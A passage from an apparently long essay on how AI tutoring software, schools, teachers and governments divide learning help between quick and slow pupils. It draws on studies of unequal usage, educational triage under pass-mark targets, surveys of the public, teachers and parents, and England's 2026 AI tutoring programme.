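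*Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) found the reverse pattern of use in a course on mathematical proof. Students with lower scores on an earlier exam, and those with less confidence in their ability, used the AI tutor more, but early access to it made no significant difference to exam results. In *Incentivizing supplemental math assignments and using AI-generated hints* (2024), students of different races used AI hints at similar rates. Without extra credit, however, students completed only about 20% of the optional assignments, and in one class Black, Hispanic and Native American students completed significantly fewer than white and Asian American students. Extra credit raised completion and reduced this gap.

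Students also don't always use the tools they like. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026), students gave an AI-supported worked example high ratings when the researchers assigned it, but few chose it when they could pick their own materials. Several chatbots now have a study mode, which guides students instead of simply giving answers. There seem to be no public records of its use by family income, so nobody outside the companies can say whether richer students turn it on more often.

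### An allocation nobody chose

Suppose Ana and Ben can each use their software for up to 12 hours. Ana uses it for one hour and Ben for nine. On the learning curves from the earlier example, she gains 3 points and he gains 12, so the gap grows from 30 points to 39. If each had used it for five hours, the gap would have been 32.2 points and their combined gain would have been 15.7 points instead of 15. Most of the widening therefore comes from unequal use. A school that wanted the highest average, the smallest gap or the most for each child would not choose these hours, but they are the result here if the school only gives both children a login.

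Ana's character does not explain all of this. Holt reports that in a Harvard study of DreamBox, teachers' and schools' practices explained more of the variation in use than pupils' preferences did. Some pupils also have parents who remind them to log on. Schools can change use a great deal. Khan Academy (2025) describes how Newark, New Jersey, made its software part of ordinary mathematics lessons. The share of pupils reaching 30 minutes a week rose from about half in 2022–23 to more than 70% the following year.

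Use of tutoring outside school hours is harder to equalize. In a randomized test with 4,763 students, Robinson, Bisht and Loeb found that messages about free tutoring had no effect when they went only to students. Messages to both parents and students raised use by 46%, and Brookings' *The good and bad of virtual on-demand tutoring*, by the same researchers, reports that they closed the gap in use between struggling students and the rest. Even so, only about a quarter of the students in this group ever logged on.

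In *Virtual Tutoring with Computer-Assisted Learning*, Oreopoulos, Dong and Low (2026) offered weekly online sessions to Toronto pupils who were falling behind on their Khan Academy work. In the first year, parents had to create an account on another company's platform and book each session, and 45% of the pupils attended a first session. In the second year, parents filled in one form and staff set up a standing appointment, and 83% attended a first session. The change wasn't randomized, so other differences between the years may have contributed to the increase. Even in the second year, pupils who had started attended in only about two out of every five weeks.

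Making help easier to reach doesn't always increase its use. In January 2026, halfway through the second year of the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made its chatbot open automatically soon after an exercise page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils sent it a message. Because practice sessions were compulsory, the school largely determined how much time these pupils spent on exercises, but each pupil still decided whether to ask for an explanation.

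### How heavy users can shape the software

Unequal use can also affect what developers build. Holt describes a seventh-grader whom the researcher Stacy Marple watched using a mathematics program. The girl had to "isolate the variable" but couldn't look up "isolate" in the program, so she clicked each answer in turn. Another program took points off pupils who watched its explanatory videos, and few watched them. Marple suggests that developers may have unintentionally made such programs better suited to high achievers.

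Data from heavy users could make this worse. In a hypothetical comparison of two hint styles among 1,000 pupils, 50 heavy users see 200 hints each and the other 950 see five each, so the heavy users account for 68% of all hints. The new style raises the chance of a right next answer by 2 percentage points for heavy users and lowers it by 3 for everyone else. It looks 0.4 points better when averaged over hints but is almost 3 points worse when averaged over pupils. A company that counts every hint equally will adopt the new style, and the pupils who already used the program least will have less reason to come back.

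A language model trained on past conversations could develop the same bias, because most of its examples would come from pupils who know how to ask. No published study seems to have measured how much this happens in tutoring products. Developers can guard against it with little effort by giving each pupil equal weight in the analysis and reporting results separately for light users, but this leaves out pupils who never log on, because there is no data on them.

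### Schools that taught to the line

Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, American states judged schools largely by the share of pupils who scored above a proficiency line. This kind of target favours pupils just below the line, and some schools concentrated on them. Education Next's *Accountability Incentives* quotes advice to teachers recorded by the sociologist Jennifer Booher-Jennings. The advice was to colour pupils who could pass with a little help yellow and those with no chance red, and to focus on "the yellow kids, the bubble kids."

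Booher-Jennings (2005), in *Below the bubble*, studied this practice, known as educational triage, at an urban elementary school in Texas. Teachers shifted help towards pupils near the pass mark. They also tried to protect the school's rating by making special education referrals for pupils who might lower it. Booher-Jennings argues that teachers cooperated because the district equated good teaching with high scores, which changed how they saw themselves and treated one another. A close study of one school can show how triage works and why decent people go along with it, but not how many schools do it or how much the neglected pupils lose.

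Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, studied the effects of pass-mark targets on test scores in Chicago. They compared fifth-graders who took the state test in 2002, when a new law had raised the stakes, with fifth-graders who took the same test the year before. They used the children's earlier scores to compare pupils who had started at the same level. Scores in reading and mathematics rose for pupils in the middle. The weakest pupils did not score higher in either subject, and the evidence of gains among the strongest was mixed.

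Something else may have changed in Chicago between the two tests, but a general improvement in teaching should have helped the weakest pupils as well. Results for sixth-graders after a 1996 city reform also suggested that the level of the standard determines which pupils get teachers' time. Neal and Schanzenbach used test scores to infer how teachers divided their time, without observing lessons, while Booher-Jennings observed teachers but had no comparison group. Each study provides evidence the other lacks, though from a different city. The Chicago results show that the weakest pupils missed out on gains, but not necessarily that they learned less than before.

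The economist Randall Reback used Texas records to calculate how much each pupil's result mattered to the school's rating. Education Week (2008) quotes the conclusion that when reading scores mattered, schools concentrated on particular pupils' reading, to the detriment of those pupils' mathematics and everyone else's reading. Reback called it "entirely subjective" whether such effects are good or bad. Someone who thinks reaching a minimum level of reading matters more than any progress beyond it could approve of them.

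### Evidence against triage

Not every study finds that the weakest pupils lose out. Reback also found that low achievers did better than expected in mathematics when many of their classmates' scores mattered to the rating, perhaps because the school improved its mathematics lessons for everyone. *Accountability Incentives* warns that accounts of triage rest almost entirely on anecdote. In its own analysis of test records, pupils below the proficiency line gained more than expected in schools that were failing their targets, and high achievers in those schools did no worse as a result.

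These findings may be compatible with the ones from Chicago. Where the pass mark is low, most pupils below it are close to it, so a school trying to raise its pass rate will help many of its weakest pupils. Where the pass mark is high for a school's pupils, the school has little reason to help the weakest, because they are unlikely to reach it. A study that groups together all pupils below the pass mark can also miss a shift in effort from those far below it to those just below it. The evidence supports the claim that pass-mark targets can draw effort away from pupils far below the mark, but not that they always do.

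### Software scored on the share who pass

The studies of triage concern teachers, but a tutoring company has the same incentive if its contract or sales depend on the share of pupils who reach proficiency. Suppose a district counts pupils who score at least 80 on this term's skills, and Cara is at 74 and Ana at 30. The company can improve its figure by sending a human tutor to Cara first. This can happen even if the company doesn't intend triage. If developers let an algorithm learn which visits raise the share of pupils reaching 80, it will probably prioritize Cara too, without any teacher seeing Ana marked in red on a list.

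Software makers can also raise the figure without teaching pupils more, either by lowering the mastery threshold or by leaving pupils out of the calculation. In the ALEKS trial, learners completed slightly more topics under the easier stopping rule but later remembered slightly less of them. A company that reports results only for pupils who used its program as recommended removes most of the weak results, much as the Texas teachers hoped to do through special education.

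The effect of a target depends heavily on what it counts. Brunskill's advice to watch skills mastered does not have the same flaw if the software sets skills at each pupil's own level, because Ana's progress in last year's fractions then counts as much as Ben's in algebra. The problem arises when the target counts only pupils who reach the standard for their grade.

For schools, C-SAIL, a research centre on education standards, recommends replacing the single pass mark with an index that has as many score categories as possible and gives more weight to growth than to current level. With a pass mark of 50, a school gets no credit for raising Ana from 40 to 48. With a cutoff every five points, it gets some credit because she passes 45. If there are very many cutoffs, all worth the same, the index is practically the average score, and a tutor built to maximize it would pursue average gain. If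 passing a lower cutoff earns more than passing a higher one, the index is a form of priority weighting, so whoever sets the points for each cutoff is also choosing the tutor's goal.

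## What the public, teachers and parents prefer

A school that has to set welfare weights can start by finding out what people would choose. Researchers have asked members of the public to divide tutoring between real pupils, surveyed teachers, and inferred teachers' priorities from how they spend their time. The results can show how many people would favour Ana over Ben, but not whether those people are right.

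### Twelve hours for a quick and a slow learner

In *How Do People Trade Off Resources Between Quick and Slow Learners?*, Falch (2021) had 2,001 American adults divide 12 hours of one-to-one tutoring between two middle school pupils, a "quick learner" and a "slow learner". The participants resembled the US population in age, gender and region, and had nothing to gain from their choice. They knew that 5% of the decisions, picked at random, would take effect, and two charities then gave those hours to real pupils.

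The median participant gave the slow learner eight hours and the quick learner four. On average, slow learners got 63% of the time. Of all participants, 70.4% gave the slow learner more than half the hours, 17.6% divided them equally and 12% favoured the quick learner. Most expected the quick learner to improve more from the same amount of tutoring, while about a fifth expected the slow learner to improve more.

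Those figures come from people who read only a basic description. Others read a version in which each hour for the slow learner cost the quick learner two, so equal shares meant four hours each instead of six. That cost raised the quick learner's average share by 5.8 percentage points, to about 43%. Telling people that the quick learner was highly motivated raised it by 2.6 points, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.066, or 0.115 after adjusting for the number of tests). The slow learner still got more on average in every version.

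Women gave quick learners about 5 points less than men did. Republicans and other voters differed by 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant, although Republicans often accept more income inequality than Democrats do.

Falch described both pupils as coming from poor families, so that people wouldn't assume only the slow learner was poor. The results therefore can't show how people would divide the hours between a poor quick learner and a rich slow one, a case on which weak and strong humane justice disagree.

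### Which goal the choices fit

After dividing the hours, participants explained their choice in their own words. Falch sorted the 1,622 answers that gave a single main reason.

| Main reason | Share of answers | Average share of hours for the slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing inequality in results | 70% | 73% |
| Giving both the same input | 22% | 50% |
| Getting the most learning or benefit to society | 4% | 29% |
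| Own experience as a quick or slow learner | 3% | About 50% |

The first row covers other views as well as support for closing the gap. One answer was that the slow learner takes more time to learn, so "he should receive more time to be taught." Someone could say this because they want to shrink the gap, give priority to whoever is behind, or want both pupils to reach some standard.

The way people divide hours also doesn't show whether they want to close the gap or give more weight to the slower learner's gains. On the learning curves invented for Ana and Ben, someone who counts Ana's points about 1.9 times as much as Ben's would give her eight hours, while someone who wants both children to gain the same amount would give her 7.7. To distinguish these motives, a researcher would have to offer an extra hour that only the quick learner could use, as in the example of the volunteer who could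 teach only Ben, but Falch's participants could only move hours between the two pupils.

Falch also asked participants to consider a quick and a slow learner who had finished school equally far short of their potential, and to say whose life would suffer more. A third said the slow learner's, a fifth said the quick learner's, and the rest saw no difference. Those who chose the slow learner had given slow learners about 7 points more of the tutoring. Participants' beliefs about which loss would harm society more had no clear link to how they divided the tutoring.

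Concern for the slow learner's own life seems to matter, as it does in the priority view. But a utilitarian who measured benefit by how well a life goes, rather than by test points, could give the same answers. Participants also answered this question after dividing the hours, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

### What teachers say they do

Rochmes, Penner and Loeb (2017), in *Educators As "Equity Warriors"*, surveyed more than 1,500 teachers in a large, diverse school district on the American west coast in 2015, and more than 2,200 in 2016. They asked teachers how they usually divided their time and offered five answers based on Jencks's principles. Almost half (48%) said they gave more time to low achievers, the answer based on strong humane justice. Another 20% gave more to the pupils who would benefit most, and just under a fifth gave everyone equal time.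 Only 10% gave more to pupils from disadvantaged backgrounds, so very few mainly rewarded effort.

The district's leaders often spoke about closing gaps between racial and income groups. But when teachers ranked the gaps they most wanted to work on, 41% to 44% put the gap between high and low achievers first, regardless of the pupils' race or income. The racial gap and the income gap each came first for 15% to 18%. A tutor that reduced differences between individual pupils would therefore fit the priorities of many of these teachers better than those of the district's leaders.

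Rochmes and colleagues also tested whether teachers' support for closing the gap between richer and poorer pupils depended on how the richer pupils fared. Teachers chose between two graphs of the district's results over five years. In one, both groups improved equally, so the gap stayed the same. In the other, poorer pupils caught up, and the researchers randomly varied the richer pupils' results. Between 62% and 65% of teachers chose to close the gap when richer pupils' results stayed flat, but only 23% did when those results fell.

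So most of these teachers would accept no improvement among richer pupils, but not a decline. A flat line presumably means that each year's richer pupils do as well as the previous year's, not that any child stops learning. The researchers left out a graph in which both groups improved and the poorer one improved faster, because it seemed too obviously the best.

These are teachers' own accounts, from one district with an unusually strong commitment to equity. But Greek teachers described themselves similarly. In *All Eyes on the Nerd?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sartori (2025) asked 1,166 of them which pupils they focused on. About half said everyone equally, and over 40% said low achievers.

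### Weights worked out from teachers' time

Teachers might not divide their time the way they say they do. Deneus and Ooghe tried to infer what teachers value from their decisions instead of asking them, using a survey of 121 Flemish primary teachers with more than 2,500 pupils.

The inference assumes that welfare weight times marginal gain is equal for every pupil who gets individual help. Suppose a teacher gives both Ana and Ben some individual time, and thinks another weekly hour of it would raise Ana's score by 6 points more than working alone would, and Ben's by 12. If the teacher still sees no reason to move time from Ana to Ben, the teacher must value a point for Ana twice as much as a point for Ben.

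Deneus and Ooghe could calculate weights for 1,189 pupils. The weights are positive for 98% of these pupils, so teachers nearly always treat a higher score as a good thing. Weights fall as scores rise from 30 to 70, stay roughly level up to 90, and fall again above that. Below 30 they seem to rise with the score, but few pupils score that low. About half of all pupils score between 70 and 90, so for many pupils the teacher's priority for weaker ones is slight. The estimates are imprecise at all score levels.

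More experienced teachers favoured low scorers more strongly. Teachers of the last two years of primary school gave extra weight to both the lowest and the highest scorers, and among the highest scorers the weight rose with the score. Deneus and Ooghe take this as a sign that teachers value high performance more as pupils approach the end of primary school.

The weights can also show favouritism. A teacher who cared more about boys would keep helping boys who gained little from it, and the calculation would give boys higher weights. Deneus and Ooghe found no significant differences by gender, home language or mother's education. But the test covers only teachers' preferences. If a teacher wrongly believes that children who speak another language at home learn slowly, that mistake distorts the weights and could hide a bias.

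The weights depend entirely on teachers' own estimates of how much pupils would gain, which makes sense for a study of preferences because teachers act on what they believe. The minutes each pupil gets don't affect the weights, as long as every pupil gets some. A teacher who gives Ana five minutes and Ben fifty gets the same weights as one who does the reverse, if both expect the same gains. Falling weights therefore come from teachers expecting stronger pupils to gain more from an extra hour, and from the assumption that teachers have already divided their time as well as they can. If a teacher goes round the class out of habit, that habit will show up as a preference for weaker pupils.

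Deneus and Ooghe checked whether teachers' answers were consistent with the assumption. For about two-thirds of the 99 teachers they could test, some set of weights could explain how they divided their time. The share rose to about four-fifths when the model allowed pupils to pass on some of the teaching they received. The other teachers may have followed a rule that no set of weights describes, or misjudged the survey's difficult questions. In their 1987 paper, Brown and Saks estimated pupils' gains from data instead of asking teachers, and inferred strongly egalitarian preferences.

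### When a strong pupil is in the group

The Greek study suggests that teachers' priorities also depend on which other pupils are present and on the teacher's aim. Each teacher read about three fictional pupils and picked one for each of four tasks: joining a theatre club, handing out copies, reading aloud and solving an exercise at the board. The teacher made each choice four times, with a different aim each time, such as completing the task successfully or benefiting the chosen pupil.

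Goulas and colleagues randomly varied which pupils were in the group. The high achiever was "exceptional", with perfect conduct, while the low achiever was "somewhat good" but easily distracted. Teachers picked a low achiever about 4 percentage points less often when the group included a high achiever, a relative fall of 8%.

Group composition could affect that figure, because groups without a high achiever were more likely to contain two low achievers. Teachers picking at random would have chosen a low achiever 50% of the time in those groups and about 44% of the time in the others. Goulas and colleagues report that their estimate stays similar when they adjust for this.

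Comparing the aims is more informative, because every teacher made choices under all of them. A high achiever's presence reduced the low achiever's chances by nearly 6 points when the aim was to get the task done well, but by only about 2 points, which was not significant, when the aim was to benefit pupils. The biggest effect, about 9 points, was for handing out copies when the teacher wanted the job done well. Missing out on that job hardly harms a child's education. But when the aim was to benefit pupils, teachers also picked low achievers more than 4 points less often for the exercise at the board, which is a chance to learn.

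These results are consistent with the Flemish ones, because a teacher can want to help weaker pupils and yet turn to a reliable one when the lesson has to keep moving. When a group had one pupil of each type, Greek teachers still picked the low achiever most often, 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the high achiever.

Goulas and colleagues also looked at records from 125 Greek high schools, which assign pupils to classes alphabetically. Weak pupils who happened to share a class with an exceptional one did worse in their final exams. Teachers may have given the weak pupils less attention, but these pupils could also have lost confidence beside a brilliant classmate, and the records can't separate the two explanations.

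### Parents and their own children

Parents seem to care more about treating their children equally than about getting equal results. An early version of *Not Playing Favorites* (Berry, Dizon-Ross and Jagnani, 2019) describes an experiment with 300 parents in southern Malawi who had at least two children in the later years of primary school. Each parent divided ten lottery tickets between the children, and the child with the winning ticket got an hour of tutoring before a mathematics test. The researchers then paid each child according to their score.

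They describe what a parent might want with a formula of this kind:

a(R₁ + R₂) − b|R₁ − R₂| − c|x₁ − x₂|

R₁ and R₂ are the payments the parent expects each child to earn, and x₁ and x₂ are the tickets each child receives. A parent who cares only about the total has b and c equal to zero. A high b means the parent dislikes unequal results, and a high c means the parent dislikes unequal help.

The researchers separated these motives by varying how much each child earned per point. Suppose each ticket adds 10 cents to the expected payment of the child who is ahead and 1 cent to that of the child who is behind. A parent who wants the highest total gives all ten tickets to the child who is ahead, for a gain of $1. A parent who wants equal payments gives more tickets to the child who is behind. A parent who wants equal help gives each child five tickets, for a gain of 55 cents, 45% less than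 the maximum.

Parents divided the tickets exactly equally in about 35% of their choices. At least 30% still did so when one child earned ten times as much per point. On average, parents gave up 40% to 50% of the payments they could have secured. When they divided tickets between two cash prizes, 97% put every ticket on one prize, so they understood how to get the most from a lottery. The children never saw how their parents divided the tickets, so fear of a quarrel is unlikely to be the main explanation.

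The Malawian parents showed no sign of wanting equal payments. In the published version, Berry, Dizon-Ross and Jagnani (2025) add an experiment with parents in higher-income countries, who cared about equal results as well as equal help. Across the two experiments, parents were willing to give up 15% to 45% of earnings to help their children equally. Berry and Dizon-Ross (2024) describe the second experiment as a hypothetical online survey, whereas the choices in Malawi had real consequences, so the method could explain part of the difference between countries.

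Equal division was about twice as common among these parents as among Falch's participants. Unlike someone dividing hours between two strangers, parents have a relationship with both children to protect. The finding applies most directly to siblings who share one tutor or one paid subscription. It doesn't show what Ben's parents would want from a school that has to choose between their son and another family's daughter.

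### Pupils, and questions about AI tutors

Pupils rarely get to answer such questions. In *Justice in the classroom*, Thorkildsen (1989) interviewed students aged 6 to 29 about the fairness of five common classroom practices. Students at every stage of schooling judged peer tutoring, in which pupils help each other learn, the fairest. Those aged 18 and over thought it less fair than younger students did, and had a higher opinion of acceleration and enrichment for quick pupils. If this still holds, Ben might find Holstein and Doroudi's suggestion that he help struggling classmates fairer now than he will at university.

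No published study seems to have asked people how an AI tutor should divide its effort between learners. *Fairness of Academic Performance Prediction for the Distribution of Support Measures* (Lünich, Keller and Marcinkowski, 2023) comes closest. It examines how fair people find different rules for distributing support to students when software predicts their performance. This is similar to a school using predictions to decide who gets a human tutor, but it differs from an AI tutor deciding how long to keep a student on fractions.

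Research on what students want from AI tutors has mostly been about the kind of help they want. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), 54.4% of 330 students would accept either a human or an AI tutor, 42% preferred a human and only 3.6% preferred an AI. More than half said an AI tutor should never give the answer directly. The preference for human tutors matters when their time is scarce. If Ana gets a human tutor and Ben gets the software, Ben may feel he got the worse deal even if he learns just as much.

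People might also judge software differently from a teacher. They may accept a teacher spending ten extra minutes with a struggling child, but object to a program that gives the same extra time by a fixed rule. Or they may trust the program more because it has no favourites. A simple test would be to repeat Falch's experiment with half the participants dividing a human teacher's hours and half setting a rule for software.

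### What preferences can settle

A school can use these studies to see which goals people are likely to resist. Few people seem to want a shared tutor to pursue only the highest average, and most of the American teachers rejected closing a gap by letting anyone's results fall. The answers are consistent with several goals between those extremes. The studies also provide little evidence about software that each child can use freely, because in nearly all of them people had a fixed amount to divide. Someone who gives Ana eight of 12 shared hours may see no reason to limit Ben's practice at home.

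People's choices also depend on what they believe about the facts. Someone who gave the quick learner more time to produce the most learning should reconsider on hearing that weaker pupils on Eedi gained more from each chat with a tutor. But the finding is no reason to change for someone who divided the hours equally because they think every child deserves the same. A school that asks people how they would split the time, but not why, will not know which answers would change with better evidence.

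Training software to copy how teachers divide their attention would avoid the need for surveys, but it would mix choices made for different reasons. The Greek teachers chose different pupils when they wanted a task done well than when they wanted pupils to benefit. Software trained on all their choices might give reliable pupils more attention just because teachers had picked them to hand out copies quickly.

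Even complete agreement wouldn't prove a goal right. If every teacher in a school preferred to give boys more help, girls would still have a fair complaint. In the same way, Ben's parents can accept that 70% of Americans would favour the slow learner and still ask why their son should get four hours. (Whether the school should follow the majority anyway is a question about who has the authority to decide.)

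Widely shared judgements have some force in moral argument, and the levelling-down objection relies on one. But they carry the most weight when people have thought about the specific case. Falch's participants knew only that one poor child learned quickly and another slowly. Many might have divided the hours differently if they had been told that the quick learner had an entrance exam the next month, or that the slow learner had already had a year of extra tutoring.

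## Who should set the goal

When Ana and Ben share a tutor, neither family can fairly decide alone how to divide the hours, and whoever does decide has to answer to both. Ben uses only his own time when he practises at home on his own software, so the choice of what to study there belongs mainly to him and his parents. A school would need a strong reason to stop him from starting next year's algebra.

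Some cases are mixed. A compulsory lesson uses Ben's time even if it takes nothing from Ana. Once the school has bought the licence for Ben's software with public money, his practice takes nothing from Ana, but that money could have paid for more of her tutor's time. A government that buys tutoring software for a whole country makes both kinds of choice at once.

### What England's programme aims for

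In January 2026 the British government promised AI tutoring tools for England's schools by the end of 2027. Its press release, *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, presents them as a way to help close the attainment gap. Only one in four disadvantaged pupils gets grade 5 or above in both GCSE English and mathematics, compared with more than half of other pupils. But in the same press release, the government also promises to push "the most able pupils to go further". The tender notice for the science and technology department's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* gives the aim as raising attainment for pupils across England, "particularly the most disadvantaged".

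Narrowing the gap and giving priority to disadvantaged pupils are different goals. Suppose disadvantaged pupils average 40 points and the rest average 60. One tool would add 6 points for disadvantaged pupils and 8 for the others, and a second would add 5 and 3. The first widens the gap to 22 points and the second narrows it to 18, but both groups score higher with the first. A buyer who wanted only the smallest gap would choose the second tool, while one who gave priority to disadvantaged pupils, regardless of the gap, would choose the first. The tender's wording fits the first tool better, and the promise to close the gap fits the second.

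According to the UK government's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, published in April, bidders had to show clearly how their product would benefit disadvantaged pupils and how pupils with different needs could use it. Both imaginary tools would pass the first test, because it doesn't require disadvantaged pupils to gain more than others.

The tools are for Years 9 and 10, when pupils are 13 to 15, and cover English, mathematics, science and modern languages. The government's figure of 450,000 refers to pupils who get free school meals, but the government intends to offer the tools to all pupils. (In January the figure covered Years 9 to 11, and the government kept it after dropping Year 11.) The Tennessee trial gave its tutor only to pupils who were behind. In England, where all pupils would be able to use the tools, the gap would narrow only if poorer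 pupils used them more or gained more from the same use. The trials of Medly, one of the products in the programme, did not make clear which group gained more.

The conditions for partner schools favour disadvantaged pupils more concretely. Each bidder had to apply with three or four state schools. At least three had to have an above-average share of pupils on free school meals (the national average is 25.7%), and no more than one could be selective. This partly addresses Holstein and Doroudi's worry that developers test early versions in privileged schools. But the schools also needed adequate inspection grades, so the first designs may not suit pupils at struggling schools. DSIT said it might bring in more deprived schools from September.

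### Where the programme stands

In mid-June the government chose Google, Pearson, Eedi, ElevenLabs, Flint, Learn Anything Education, Medly AI and Zero Gravity for contracts worth £300,000 each before tax. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* lists the six British firms the government publicized and notes that Pearson is working with Anthropic. Within weeks, PA Consulting had replaced Google. *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools* (Kenney, 2026) quotes the government as saying it would not be right to offer one supplier better terms than the rest. In July a new prime minister dissolved DSIT, which ran the programme with the Department for Education, and it was unclear which department would take over DSIT's share.

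The contracts for DSIT's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* pay only for research and development. According to the award notice, the government would buy tools for schools separately. The government will own the quality standard the work produces and share it with other companies, while each supplier keeps the rights to its own prototype. So the government has not yet chosen which tools to buy, and it could still put a clearer goal into the standard or the purchase contracts.

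In December 2026 the suppliers are partway through a year of development with schools, and the government still plans to make tools available nationally in 2027. No results from the programme seem to be public. Eedi has separately started a 12-week trial with 1,525 pupils in ten secondary schools, which it describes in *Launched*.

Other evidence the government might rely on is weak. *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026) reports that a government-backed pilot could not substantiate most companies' claims about their products. Ministers now plan to certify educational software, but it is unclear whether companies would have to take part (Kenney, 2026, *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'*).

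The government is also building national benchmarks, which are standard tests of the AI models behind the tools. The programme's web page, *AI Classroom Tutors*, describes them as tests of teaching quality and safety that are not yet meant to tell schools which tools are suitable. A model could do very well on these tests while the product built on it helped Ben far more than Ana. Athene Donald, a physicist who chairs the education department's science council, argues that the evidence has to cover such differences. Donald (2026) warns in *AI and Inequalities in Schools* that any framework that doesn't cover whether a tool works differently for disadvantaged groups could increase inequality by accident.

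### Why governments have a claim, and how they misuse it

A government has the strongest claim to decide how to share public money between pupils, because taxpayers provide the money and voters can remove the people who spend it. It can also consider children whose parents never contact the school. But it is far from the classroom and tends to rely on simple measures. Elected politicians introduced the pass-mark targets that led some American schools to concentrate on pupils close to passing. Donald describes a similar problem in England, where new school inspections judge inclusion without allowing for which pupils a school admits. The secondary schools with the most pupils with special educational needs were five times as likely to fall below the expected standard as those with the fewest. If the government judged tutoring tools this way, companies would have a reason to avoid the schools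 that most need help.

### The tutors' complaint

The Tutors' Association, which represents about 1,500 tutors and 500 organizations, objects that the government didn't consult its members. In *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, Kenney reports its officers' claim that tutors know more than classroom teachers about using AI in one-to-one teaching, which the programme is trying to imitate. Tutors have a stake in the matter because they could lose work, but they could still be right about their expertise.

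Their second complaint is about oversight. Designing a tool with teachers doesn't guarantee that a teacher is present when a child uses it, and one teacher can't read every conversation in a class of 30. Susan Acland-Hood, the education department's most senior official, told a parliamentary committee that the tools are mainly for work outside lessons, such as homework, and would complement good teaching. That addresses the fear that pupils will spend lessons in front of screens, but it strengthens the worry about oversight, because no teacher will be watching if Ana tells the tutor at nine in the evening that she is being hurt at home.

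### Whether poorer pupils will get a weaker substitute

A more basic objection is that richer families will keep buying human tutors while poorer children get software. Pepe Di'Iasio, who heads a school leaders' union, regrets that ministers seem unwilling to revive a national programme of human tutoring. GB News' *AI teachers set to be rolled out in British classrooms* quotes him saying that closing the gap "cannot be done on the cheap".

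The government supports its plans with the finding that one-to-one tutoring speeds up learning by about five months. That figure describes tutoring in general, and the government says one goal is for the new tools to match the quality of such tutoring. Two Cambridge studies reported in early December 2026 suggest that AI tools may still fall short. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that teaching mathematics with AI is fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. According to Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026), one AI tool struggled to give pupils high-quality feedback.

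The other study is a randomized trial by University of Cambridge researchers, described in Eastmoney's *AI tutoring falls short of teachers in helping students master hard problems* (2026, in Chinese). Students aged 16 to 18 at one English college worked on difficult mathematics questions in two 20-minute rounds. Some used Khan Academy's AI tutor, some worked one-on-one with a teacher, and some used a search engine with its AI features turned off. The AI tutor and the teachers gave hints rather than answers.

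Students with a teacher solved the most problems, but those with the AI tutor rated their own effort higher. Afterwards, 19.2% of the AI group felt stressed, compared with 5.8% of the teacher group and 32% of the search group. The trial was short, took place at one college and involved older students than the English programme will serve, so it's weak evidence about what a year of AI tutoring would do for that programme's students.

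The best reply to the objection is that few poor pupils would get a human tutor if they didn't have an AI one. The eight contracts cost £2.88 million with tax, or £6.40 for each of the 450,000 pupils. That would buy about 13 minutes with a tutor who charges £30 an hour. If Ana would otherwise do her homework alone, an AI tutor can help her even if it is worse than a person. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low found a small gain from Khan Academy practice with its chatbot, even compared with daily remedial lessons.

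But the £2.88 million doesn't cover buying tools for schools or training teachers to use them, and the government hasn't said what those would cost. If it funded both, it would have to compare the software with human tutoring for the same price. The reply also assumes that Ana will use the tool. In *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, the Stanford researcher Susanna Loeb says there is no solid research showing that AI tutoring can work at scale in the United States, where most children don't stay with these programs long enough to benefit. If ministers cite the software as a reason not to pay for human tutors, poorer pupils could be worse off than they would have been without the programme.

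### Developers

Developers already make many of the decisions that affect who gains. They set the mastery threshold, the order of topics and the point at which a hint appears, and most schools keep the default settings. Developers know how the software works and can test changes on thousands of pupils. That gives them a good claim to decide how to reach a goal, but not to choose how much one pupil's progress counts compared with another's. They also have a commercial reason to please whoever renews the contract.

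Some providers make their goal clear. Alpha School, an American chain of private schools, advertises that children can learn twice as fast with about two hours a day of academic work on adaptive software. This goal is to maximize each child's gains, and parents who pay for it know roughly what they are buying. The Austin campus charged $40,000 a year in 2025. When parents use their own money, the school has little reason to weigh their child's progress against that of children elsewhere. If a state pays the fees through a voucher, taxpayers also have a stake in the goal, because the same money could have paid to teach someone else.

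The published rules for general chatbots concern the person in the conversation. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has been organized since October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. Within OpenAI's limits, a model should serve what people value and usually treat their instructions as the clearest sign of that. If Ben asks for harder algebra, these rules favour helping him, but they set no goal for the gap between him and Ana.

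This makes sense when each child has a separate account, but the company does choose between learners when it decides what free users get. Limiting messages for people who don't pay allocates tutoring based on money, even if nobody at the company thinks of it as educational policy.

### Schools and teachers

Schools decide which software to buy, how many lessons to use it in and which pupils their human tutors visit. Teachers then decide whom to help in a particular lesson. They can act on information the software lacks, like the teacher who gave a heartbroken pupil the day off from mathematics. Unlike developers, they also have to explain their decisions to parents they meet in person.

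Teachers can still misjudge what a pupil would gain, or help whoever is easiest to teach. Two pupils with the same needs may get very different amounts of help just because they are in different classes. Teachers also need to understand the software to overrule it sensibly. Donald cites a Royal Society survey in which only 14% of teachers were confident in all three parts of AI literacy: how AI works, how to use it safely, and how to judge its effects on society. A teacher who can't tell why the software has kept Ana on fractions may accept or reject its choice without good reason.

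### Parents and learners

Parents control most of a child's time at home and can pay for more help. They usually care about the child more than any official does, and they know when another hour of practice would be too upsetting. They therefore have a strong claim to decide how their child spends free time. Their claim over hours shared with other children is much weaker, because they have no duty to represent those children. A school that gives extra tutoring to children whose parents ask for it will tend to help families with the time and confidence to ask.

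Learners already decide whether to ask for help, whether to read an explanation and often whether to log on at all. Their claim to set the goal grows with age. An adult learning Python may sensibly skip a topic, while a nine-year-old who skips fractions may not understand what that rules out later. Older students can also choose badly, because they can't know what they are missing in a subject they have never studied, but they do know which goals matter to them. If Ana wants to pass mathematics so that she can train as a nurse, a tutor that pushes her towards a competition is wasting her time, even if it raises her score.

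### What the law requires

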